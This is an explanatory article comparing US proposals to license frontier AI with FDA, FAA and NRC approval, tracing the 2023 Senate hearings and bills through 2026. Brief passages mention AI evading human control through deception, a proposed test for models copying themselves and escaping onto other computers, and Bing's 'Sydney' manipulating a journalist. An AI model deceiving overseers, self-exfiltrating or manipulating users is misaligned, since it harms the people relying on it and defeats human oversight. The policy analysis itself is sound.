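# Proposals to license frontier AI in the United States on the model of the FDA or FAA

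## What it would mean to license frontier AI

Licensing frontier AI would make it illegal to train, use or release one of the most capable AI models without the government's permission, which the government could refuse or later withdraw. American law already requires a drug maker to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new drug, and an aircraft maker to have its design certified by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 2023, senators, heads of AI companies, researchers and campaign groups have proposed similar rules for AI. Their proposals vary a good deal, and several of the later ones replace the license with mandatory testing or a power to block a release. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

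### From chips to release

"Frontier AI" here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts today may not count in two years. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include letting a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. They include models that could be dangerous, not just those known to be, because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows what a model can do. They exclude single-purpose software, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, and suggest more targeted rules for it.

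A developer of such a model first needs computing power, or "compute", which comes from thousands of specialized chips that it buys or rents from a cloud company. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Staff then test the model and often use it inside the company before releasing it. The developer may offer the public a chatbot, give other businesses access through a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

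A government could require a developer to get permission before acquiring compute, training a model, using it internally, or releasing it. Earlier checkpoints give the regulator less to inspect. A regulator reviewing a chip purchase learns who the buyer is and how much computing it plans to do. Before training, the regulator can examine the developer's plans and security, but it can't measure what the model does until the last two checkpoints, when there is a model to test.

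That seems to favor requiring a license only at release, which is also the closest match to drug approval. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why a release license might still be inadequate. Thieves can steal a model before its release, or an insider can leak it. Developers also test models on a small scale and use them internally, which blurs the line between building and deploying. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer uses them to produce something else. Some other fields already require permission at an early stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspections. If a developer publishes a model's weights, withdrawing the license does not bring back the copies people have downloaded, so nearly all of the license's protection has to come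 before release.

### Registration, audit, license and premarket approval

Suppose a company called Tamarack plans to train a model larger than any it has built before.

Under a registration rule, Tamarack tells a government office who it is and what it is building, and can begin training the same day. The office gains information and can fine Tamarack for failing to file or for filing something false, but it cannot refuse permission to train.

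An audit is a check of a company's claims or procedures by someone outside the company. Suppose Tamarack has published a policy promising to test every model for its usefulness to bioterrorists, and an auditor finds from the records that staff skipped the test last time. The finding may embarrass Tamarack, or lead to a fine if some other rule provides for one, but by itself it does not stop the next release. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have required audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Even audits have proved hard to agree on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, says that legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their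 bills before the governors signed them, while Illinois kept it.

A license is permission to do something that is illegal without it. If Tamarack needs one to train large models, it might have to meet the conditions that Anderljung and colleagues suggest for a development license, which are to show that it can protect its weights from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and assesses the risks before each training run. The regulator can refuse. If it grants the license, Tamarack may be able to train several models under it, as long as it keeps to the terms.

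Premarket approval is a license for one product, which the regulator gives only after judging evidence about that product. Tamarack's good record helps it little here, because it has to submit test results for each new model and wait for a decision. People often call both arrangements "licensing", but the difference matters a great deal for cost and delay, since a company license involves periodic checks on the company, while premarket approval makes every new model wait for review.

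### Where the idea came from

The comparison with the FDA predates ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017), then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed a federal agency that would keep certain new algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use. The agency would sort algorithms by how well people could predict and explain their behavior, from fixed lists of instructions to systems that improve themselves, and would leave the great majority alone. For the rest, it could set standards, require disclosure or, in the strictest case, require premarket approval, which Tutt counted "among the most aggressive positions an agency could take."

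Tutt based his argument on the similarities between complex algorithms and complex drugs. Buyers cannot judge either for themselves, the harm may be serious, and injuries are often hard to trace to their cause, which makes lawsuits a slow remedy. Tutt also read the FDA's history as a series of disasters, each of which persuaded Congress to give the agency more power, and he wanted Congress to act before the first disaster with algorithms.

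The analogy is weaker for frontier models than for most of the systems Tutt had in mind, which did one job each. For self-driving cars, Tutt suggested a standard of 95% statistical confidence of fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. An agency could also approve a driving algorithm for highways only. A frontier model writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts. No single accident rate covers all these uses, so the regulator would first have to decide what to measure.

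"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety," published by Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, two months after the first Senate hearing on the subject, treats licensing as one option among several. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. A government could instead start with voluntary certification, or give an authority the power to punish companies that break safety rules. Both let a developer act first, whereas a license requires approval beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They worried that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licenses. Their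 case for it therefore depends on how dangerous the models are and whether other approaches are adequate, and the paper cannot settle either question for the models of 2026.

The public seemed fairly receptive. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs, and a later survey that found 70% support. The R Street Institute objected to the whole approach in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. The AI Now Institute, a research group that took the FDA comparison more seriously, warned that the approach could lead to "check-box certification" and draw attention away from existing enforcement powers.

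### Four questions to ask of each proposal

Two bills that use the word "license" can differ greatly in what they cover, what evidence they require, who judges that evidence, and what happens if the regulator does not respond.

Whether a licensing law applies usually depends on a threshold. A compute threshold is a cutoff in the number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues offer 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example, which they estimated would cost about $100 million or more in compute alone. A developer can work out in advance whether its training run would exceed the threshold, and anyone who can afford such a run can probably afford to comply. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train equally capable models. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then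 after three years a run of 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, one eighth of the threshold, would produce a model as capable as those the law was first meant to cover. Legislators could lower the threshold over time, but they would still have to deal with a developer who downloads a published model from just below the threshold and trains it further.

A capability threshold covers models based on what they can do, such as help design a pathogen. It tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold does. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, preferred it to tiers based on size when he testified in May 2023, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But finding out what a model can do requires testing it, so a developer may not know before training whether it needs permission to train. A compute threshold therefore suits an early checkpoint better and a capability threshold suits a late one, though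 a bill could use both.

The evidence required might be a completed form, the results of specified tests, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A related question is who bears the burden of proof. Premarket approval requires the developer to show that the model is safe, while other schemes require the government to show that it is dangerous. The two may lead to much the same result if good tests exist, but without them neither side can prove its point, so the side with the burden loses. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities was lacking, so where the burden falls has practical consequences.

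The judge could be the developer itself, an outside auditor, an existing department or a new agency. The bills before Congress in 2026 differed on this. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described one that would put the Commerce Department in charge of AI safety and another that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Developers have much of the expertise, and a regulator that lacks its own has to rely on theirs. This is one way that regulators come to serve the companies they regulate, which is known as regulatory capture.

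The last question, what happens if officials miss their deadline, gets the least attention but may matter most in practice. Suppose the law gives them 90 days to rule on Tamarack's model and they don't decide in time. Under an ordinary license, Tamarack must keep waiting, so a short-staffed agency can delay a release by doing nothing. If the law treats a missed deadline as approval, Tamarack can release the model unexamined. A blocking power, meaning authority to stop an otherwise legal release, always lets the release go ahead if officials don't act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering such a power in September 2026, with a right for the company to challenge the decision in federal court.

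### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

- May 2023: Altman and Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, recommend an AI agency to a Senate subcommittee.
- September 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish a framework that includes licensing.
- 2024: The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, publishes a model bill built on permits. In September California's governor vetoes a state bill on frontier models, S.B. 1047.
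- September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce S. 2938, on federal testing of advanced AI. California enacts a lighter law, S.B. 53, and New York follows in December with the RAISE Act.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft that becomes the FRONTIER Act, to which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, gives the number H.R. 9925. An executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
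- July 2026: Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran propose a "kill switch" bill, which Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covered.
- September 2026: OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluation before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiate over the blocking power.
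- October 2026: Politico obtains a draft bill by Anthropic with a blocking power for severe threats, an account of which appears in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

None of the federal bills on this list has become law. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on theirs, but House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before the election, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a joint bill before the election. The Democrats won, and in late November they were still debating how to set up guardrails in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Senator proposes select committee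 on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

The state laws in California and New York require disclosure but let developers decide whether to release a model. The federal government has nonetheless restricted access to frontier models once, using a power Congress created for other purposes. According to CSIS, on June 12, 2026, it used an export control directive to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen. The models became available again on July 1.

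## How the FDA and the FAA approve drugs and aircraft

A drug maker has to give the FDA a chance to stop it from testing a new drug on people, long before it applies to sell the drug. The FAA approves an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it, and each finished aircraft. Advocates of AI licensing often mention the two agencies together, but the FDA relies mainly on trials of the product, while the FAA relies largely on analysis of the design and of how the manufacturer developed it.

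### Testing a drug on people

A drug developer that wants to start human trials files an Investigational New Drug application. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application must contain animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed studies and any earlier results in humans. A team of FDA specialists, including a physician, a statistician and a chemist, has 30 days to review it.

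According to an internal FDA manual, the application takes effect and trials can go ahead 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading materials for volunteers, and too little information about the risks. The FDA describes holds as rare. More often, its reviewers send comments, and developers can ignore suggestions as long as their trials meet federal standards. At this first checkpoint, the FDA's power is closer to blocking trials than to licensing them, which people who propose an "FDA for AI" seldom mention.

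The trials themselves usually run in three phases, and the FDA gives typical figures for each.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Get early evidence of benefit and more safety data | About 33% |
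| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and look for rarer or long-term side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column shows that only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 pass all three phases. Most failures happen before the FDA has to decide whether to approve a drug for sale.

The number of participants limits what a trial can detect. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug and one person in 1,000 has a certain side effect. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 95%. If the side effect affects one person in 10,000, the chance falls to about 26%, and a single case might look like a coincidence. The chances are lower in a real trial with 3,000 participants, because some usually take a placebo or another drug instead. The FDA therefore has to rely on evidence gathered after approval to detect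 rare harms.

### Evidence that a drug works

The developer must apply again to sell the drug. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* provisions, no one may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect, and the applicant must submit full reports of the studies of the drug's safety.

Under a 1938 act, drug makers had to submit evidence of safety, but an application took effect automatically, and the company could sell the drug, unless the FDA objected in time. In 1962 Congress also required evidence of effectiveness and barred companies from selling a drug until the FDA approved it. According to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the FDA must now refuse an application if "substantial evidence" of effectiveness is lacking.

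The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the legal definition of substantial evidence. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and it must allow such experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label when used as the label describes.

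Drug trials need controls because sick people often get better without treatment. They may also feel better because they expect to, and a doctor who hopes the drug works may overstate their progress in the records. Researchers therefore compare people who take the drug with people who don't. They assign patients to the two groups at random, usually hide who is in which group, and choose in advance which outcome to measure. The FDA prefers outcomes that matter to patients directly, such as survival. It also accepts some surrogate endpoints, which are substitutes that researchers can measure sooner and expect to predict a real benefit.

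The number of such trials a developer needs has recently changed. *Step 3* still calls for data from two large controlled trials. But *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, another senior official, had announced a new default of one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". Former FDA leaders criticized how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The June draft guidance follows the same approach. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the guidance may mean the FDA has to justify any demand for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). Practice had already moved in this direction. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016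 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

The second trial was meant to make it less likely that a useless drug would pass by luck. Statisticians commonly set the bar so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of passing one trial, which gives it a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. When there is only one trial, confirmatory evidence has to provide the added assurance that a second would have given. This evidence can come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, from trials of other drugs that work in the same way, or from good records of how patients fare without treatment.

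Even a 1 in 40 chance of passing a useless drug can be too high if most candidate drugs are useless. Imagine 1,000 candidates, of which 100 work, and a single trial that detects 90% of those that do. It would pass 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that passed would do nothing. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA warns in the draft that the usual threshold may be too lenient for drugs that were unlikely to work in the first place, though it would accept a looser one in some other cases. A legislator who wanted to copy "the FDA standard" for AI would therefore have to choose between versions of it, and most people probably have the older, stricter one in mind.

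### Benefit, risk and the review period

The FDA can reject a drug even when there is substantial evidence that it works. All drugs have adverse effects, so the FDA considers a drug "safe" if its benefits outweigh its risks when patients use it as the label directs. In the draft guidance, the FDA adds that a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. A cancer drug that makes most patients ill for weeks may be worth approving if it prolongs their lives, but the same side effects would rule out a new headache pill. The FDA therefore has to judge a drug for a stated use, and it has no fixed maximum rate of harm, whereas aircraft systems have numerical targets.

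The FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry, whose fees pay for much of the reviewing. Its *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* commits it to act on 90% of standard applications for new kinds of drug within 10 months, and on 90% of priority applications within 6. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the targets are about 12 and 8 months from submission. If the company submits major new data during the review, the FDA may take another three months.

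"Act" here means reach a decision, which may be a letter listing the application's deficiencies. The FDA usually meets these targets. In a report on fiscal year 2025, the agency said it had so far met them for 100% of both standard and priority applications for new kinds of drug, and was meeting 8 of its 10 review goals overall. By the FDA's figures, a Phase 3 trial alone takes one to four years, so an applicant typically spends much more time producing the evidence than waiting for a decision.

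In June 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a pilot program to speed up the first human trials. Developers would prepare their applications with approved research institutions and submit them in pieces. The agency also said companies could save 6 to 12 months by sending only the manufacturing data it needs at that stage, since some had been sending more.

After approving a drug, the FDA can require further studies, and it monitors reports of harm, partly through a system called Sentinel. Phase 4 trials, which researchers run after approval, typically involve several thousand patients. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Social Security Administration reproduces as *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lists the grounds for withdrawing an approval. One is that the drug "is not shown to be safe" when new clinical experience or new tests are considered together with the earlier evidence. The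 FDA therefore has to show that the evidence no longer establishes the drug's safety, not that the drug is dangerous, so much of the burden stays with the maker even after years of sales. The maker can demand a hearing before the FDA withdraws approval.

### Three certificates for an aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for the manufacturing of that design, and an airworthiness certificate for each individual aircraft. It audits the manufacturer's quality system before granting a production certificate. According to the agency's *Production Certificates*, the manufacturer can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds under the approved system without proving anything further.

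Getting the type certificate is the hard part. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency and the applicant first settle which rules apply to the design. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. It can also grant an exemption, or accept a different safety measure if the applicant shows that it is equally safe. The applicant then drafts a plan for showing that the design complies with each regulation, by tests, analyses, inspections or simulations. FAA staff evaluate this plan before they inspect prototypes and authorize the official flight tests, so the two sides agree on what will count as evidence before most of it is produced.

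According to the FAA, certifying a new aircraft type can take 5 to 9 years. Amending the certificate of an existing type, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX, typically takes 3 to 5 years. These periods cover much of the design and testing work, so they can't be compared directly with the FDA's 10-month review target.

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff, who oversee nearly all civil aircraft, engines and propellers in the country. The FAA delegates some of the checking to qualified people and organizations, as federal law allows, and some form of delegation has existed since the 1920s. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's employees carry out certain checks on the FAA's behalf and may issue airworthiness certificates after inspecting the aircraft. The FAA says that it has never let companies certify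 themselves and that it stays directly involved with novel features.

Drug developers also produce most of the evidence about their own products, but FDA staff evaluate it. The FAA's system of delegation goes further by letting the applicant's employees make some of the official findings. This gives the FAA access to expertise it would struggle to hire, but it means relying on people paid by the company they are checking. Pressure from employers appears to have been a real problem, since in September 2022 the FAA issued a final policy that requires manufacturers with delegated authority to investigate and report any interference with these employees, and lets the employees speak to FAA officials at any time.

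### One in a billion flight hours

For airliners and other large airplanes, the FAA sorts possible failures by their consequences. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. It must not result from any single failure, and it must be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA guidance document, defines this as an average probability of about one in a billion (10<sup>−9</sup>) or less per flight hour. A hazardous condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, may occur up to about once in 10 million flight hours, and a major one, which might cause some injuries, up to about once in 100,000.

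The billion comes from British work on the Concorde in the 1960s. Officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that roughly 10% of them resulted from faults in the airplane's systems. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Analyzing every hazard together proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk:

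10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour.

The target applies to one failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the whole airplane. The FAA also says that the target is not a goal for the accident rate. It is based on some very round numbers, and the FAA defends it mainly by pointing out that airplanes built to it have had an acceptable safety record, which a new technology cannot offer.

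A manufacturer could not demonstrate such a rate by flying. If the true rate were exactly one in a billion hours, the average wait for one failure would be about 114,000 years of continuous flight. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, the manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of flight without such a failure. This assumes that failures occur at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>, which is 5% when λ is 10<sup>−9</sup> and T is about 3 billion. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours.

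Engineers can estimate the risk of a rare aircraft failure by testing the parts and calculating the risk for the whole. Suppose an airplane can fly on any one of three hydraulic systems, and each system fails on average once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail during a one-hour flight is 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>, or one in a billion. The 1,000-hour figure is easy to check. A laboratory that ran 100 units for that long, about six weeks, would expect about 100 failures.

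Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If the pipes of all three systems run through the same part of the tail, one piece of debris could cut them all. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. It also pays special attention to failures that nobody notices when they happen, because an airplane may then fly for weeks with less protection than its pilots believe. It does not accept a calculation as proof without engineering judgment to support it.

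Software reliability is harder to measure, since software doesn't wear out and every copy contains the same mistakes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible ways around the testing problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running at ten inputs a second. Another is to have separate teams write several versions, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible experiment could establish that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

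For complex systems, the FAA accepts evidence about how people built them. It acknowledges in *System Design and Analysis* that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states a system might enter, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned series of steps to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished system. They write down everything the system must do, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design satisfies it. The worse the possible consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. An industry standard, DO-178, covers software. Development assurance gives the FAA grounds for believing that a careful process has removed the serious errors, but it doesn't produce a measured failure rate for the software. This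 is weaker evidence than a trial provides, though probably the best available for failures this rare.

The FAA relies more on calculation than the FDA does because engineers understand an airplane's parts well enough to predict a good deal about the whole. The FAA still requires extensive ground and flight tests. The FDA inspects drug factories, but it depends mainly on trials in patients because a chemist cannot predict from a molecule's structure how it will affect thousands of people. The agencies also look for harms of very different frequency. A drug trial can measure a side effect that occurs in one patient in a hundred, and the FDA may accept that side effect because of the drug's benefit. The FAA wants to rule out events too rare to observe in a test program.

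### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Senators have also invoked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear reactors. It offers the closest precedent for requiring a license before training, because a company needs permission before it starts to build. Traditionally, the company obtained a construction permit first and an operating license later. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for a single license that covers both. Each license is for a particular plant at a particular site. The applicant submits a safety analysis of possible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. Most of the evidence is analysis, as it is at the FAA, because accident rates can't be measured by testing reactors until they melt down. One NRC benchmark is a core-damage accident no more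 than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors only just met it, the country would have such an accident about once a century.

The NRC also supervises plants more closely than the FDA supervises drugs or the FAA supervises aircraft in use. NRC inspectors work full-time at every operating plant. An operating license lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed for up to 20 years at a time. Reviews of new reactors have often taken years, and in May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for them.

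### The three agencies compared

| | FDA (drugs) | FAA (large airplanes) | NRC (reactors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object licensed | One drug for stated uses | A design, its production, and each aircraft | One plant at one site |
| When the company needs permission | Before sale; human trials may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects | Before mass production and before each aircraft enters service | Before construction and before operation |
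| Typical time | Target of 10 months for a standard review or 6 for priority, after a 60-day filing period | 5 to 9 years for a new type, including much of the development work | Often years; the 2025 order calls for an 18-month limit |
| Main evidence | Controlled trials in people | Analysis of the design, records of its development, and ground and flight tests | Analysis of possible accidents, the design and the site |
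| Burden of proof | On the developer before sale; on the FDA to justify a hold on trials | On the applicant, for every rule that applies to the design | On the applicant, to give reasonable assurance of adequate protection |

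## What witnesses and senators proposed at the 2023 hearings

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held three hearings on AI in 2023, on May 16, July 25 and September 12. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired them, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Most of the nine witnesses accepted that at least some AI should need a license, but the proposals differed on whether the license would cover a model, its public release, its development, a company or a particular use.

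### A license for the most capable models

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave one of the fullest descriptions of a licensing system at the May hearing, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three rules in plain English. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted models to pass a set of tests before deployment, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the agency's thresholds, such as a minimum score on a particular question.

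The license in this plan seems to cover the developer's project, while the tests apply to each model. If so, a developer whose model failed could fix it and try again, and would lose its license only for something worse, such as hiding results. The FAA similarly certifies factories and designs separately. Altman's answer did not mention weighing benefits against risks, which is central to drug approval. A model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities would presumably stay off the market however useful it was.

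Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define which models the law would cover. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest but preferred a capability threshold, and gave two examples: a model that could influence a person's behavior or beliefs, and a model that could help create new biological agents. The biological example covers fairly few models, but the influence example could cover almost any chatbot, since people change their minds after reading ordinary text. Congress would have to specify how much influence is too much. Altman was speaking off the cuff and offered to send Ossoff a more careful answer. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold.

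Altman was less clear about when the license would begin to apply. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing anyone. Altman replied that the license was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match people at most kinds of thinking, and that the models of 2023 didn't need one. This suggests that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have been exempt. Yet earlier that morning he had said yes when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need licenses.

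It is also unclear at what stage a developer would need a license. Altman told Kennedy that models should pass their tests before deployment, but in his opening statement he mentioned licenses for development as well as release. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause, Altman spoke of standards that a model must meet "before training." A license to train a model could not depend on tests of that model, though it might depend on tests of the developer's previous one.

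### Approval before a wide release

Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, told Kennedy that he wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment, and then an agency that would monitor models in use and could recall them. He later told Hirono that the developer should have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and that scientifically qualified outsiders should judge it. This is premarket approval with the burden of proof on the developer. It is closer to drug law than Altman's plan is, because the regulator could accept a real danger if the benefit was large enough.

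Marcus wanted the review requirement to depend on the number of users. He objected to companies releasing a product to 100 million people without outside review, but thought they could release it to a million or even 10 million and learn from what went wrong. He compared the review to a clinical trial, although a typical Phase 3 drug trial has at most about 3,000 participants. A developer could reach 10 million people, more than 3,000 times as many, before it needed permission. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, since most people who try one risk much less than people who take an untested drug.

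The number of users is a sensible measure for several of the harms that worried Marcus, such as bad medical advice and political misinformation, because these grow with the size of the audience. It works badly for weapons, because one user may be enough to cause the harm, and a specialized biology model with a few thousand customers would never reach the threshold.

Marcus cited ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI had released that spring, as an example of what reviewers might look for. A few weeks after the release, someone outside the company made Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave an AI system access to the internet and to source code. Marcus wanted an agency to ask about cybersecurity before a company released a product like the plugins. But anyone reviewing the plugins would have had to guess what other people would build with them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company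 Anthropic, said in July that systems like Auto-GPT were not yet very effective, though he found the direction "quite concerning."

Marcus's example for recalls was "Sydney," the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which in February 2023 urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Marcus said he would have withdrawn it temporarily, and that Microsoft's failure to do so had persuaded him to work on policy. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in September that only 20,000 people had access to the chatbot at the time, that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break it, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day.

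Smith's account gives some support to Marcus's idea of releasing a model in stages, since a small release exposed a fault before the product reached millions of people. Microsoft decided for itself that a quick repair was enough, but an agency with the recall power Marcus proposed could have taken the chatbot off the market until the agency was satisfied.

### A license to build

Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power. He said nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also governs construction. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI tools, and he thought the prospect of being put out of business would give companies a reason to behave well. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, made the same comparison and added that AI systems should undergo independent testing. Altman called the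 comparison "a great analogy."

A law that followed the reactor analogy literally would require developers to get a license before training a model, which is much stricter than what Altman had described to Kennedy. Developers could not predict an untrained model's failures the way engineers can analyze a reactor's possible accidents before it is built. Marcus had told the same hearing that even the makers of AI systems don't entirely understand how they work.

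Welch's independent tests could take place only after training. His version therefore needs either two permissions, like the traditional construction permit and operating license for a reactor, or a single license at release, which would not cover building the model. Neither senator addressed this. They were probably using nuclear power to argue that AI should need some kind of license, and had not yet chosen which kind.

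Welch and Graham also both wanted a new federal commission. Welch told the hearing that he had introduced a Digital Commission Act the year before, when he was in the House, and would reintroduce it with Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat. He argued that Congress could not keep up with technology, and that it had created commissions before, when railroads were mistreating farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. His commission would deal with social media as well as AI, and with problems such as privacy, bias, intellectual property and disinformation. Congress would still have to define its powers. Graham joined Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, in a separate bill that summer for a commission that would license dominant online platforms. Because that license would depend on a platform's size, it could miss a dangerous model made by a small company.

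### Licenses for people and organizations

At the Senate Judiciary Committee's July hearing, Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for "licenses for people and organizations" that work with AI (*Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, and would have to allow independent audits. The rules would also restrict AI systems that posed unacceptable risks.

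Bengio listed four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. A personal license mainly concerns access. The FAA similarly requires pilots to hold a certificate, even to fly an aircraft whose design it has approved. Under an AI law that followed this example, an engineer at a licensed company might need a license too, and could lose it for misconduct without the company losing its own. But a regulator can learn little about what a developer's next model can do from knowing that the developer is careful and well trained.

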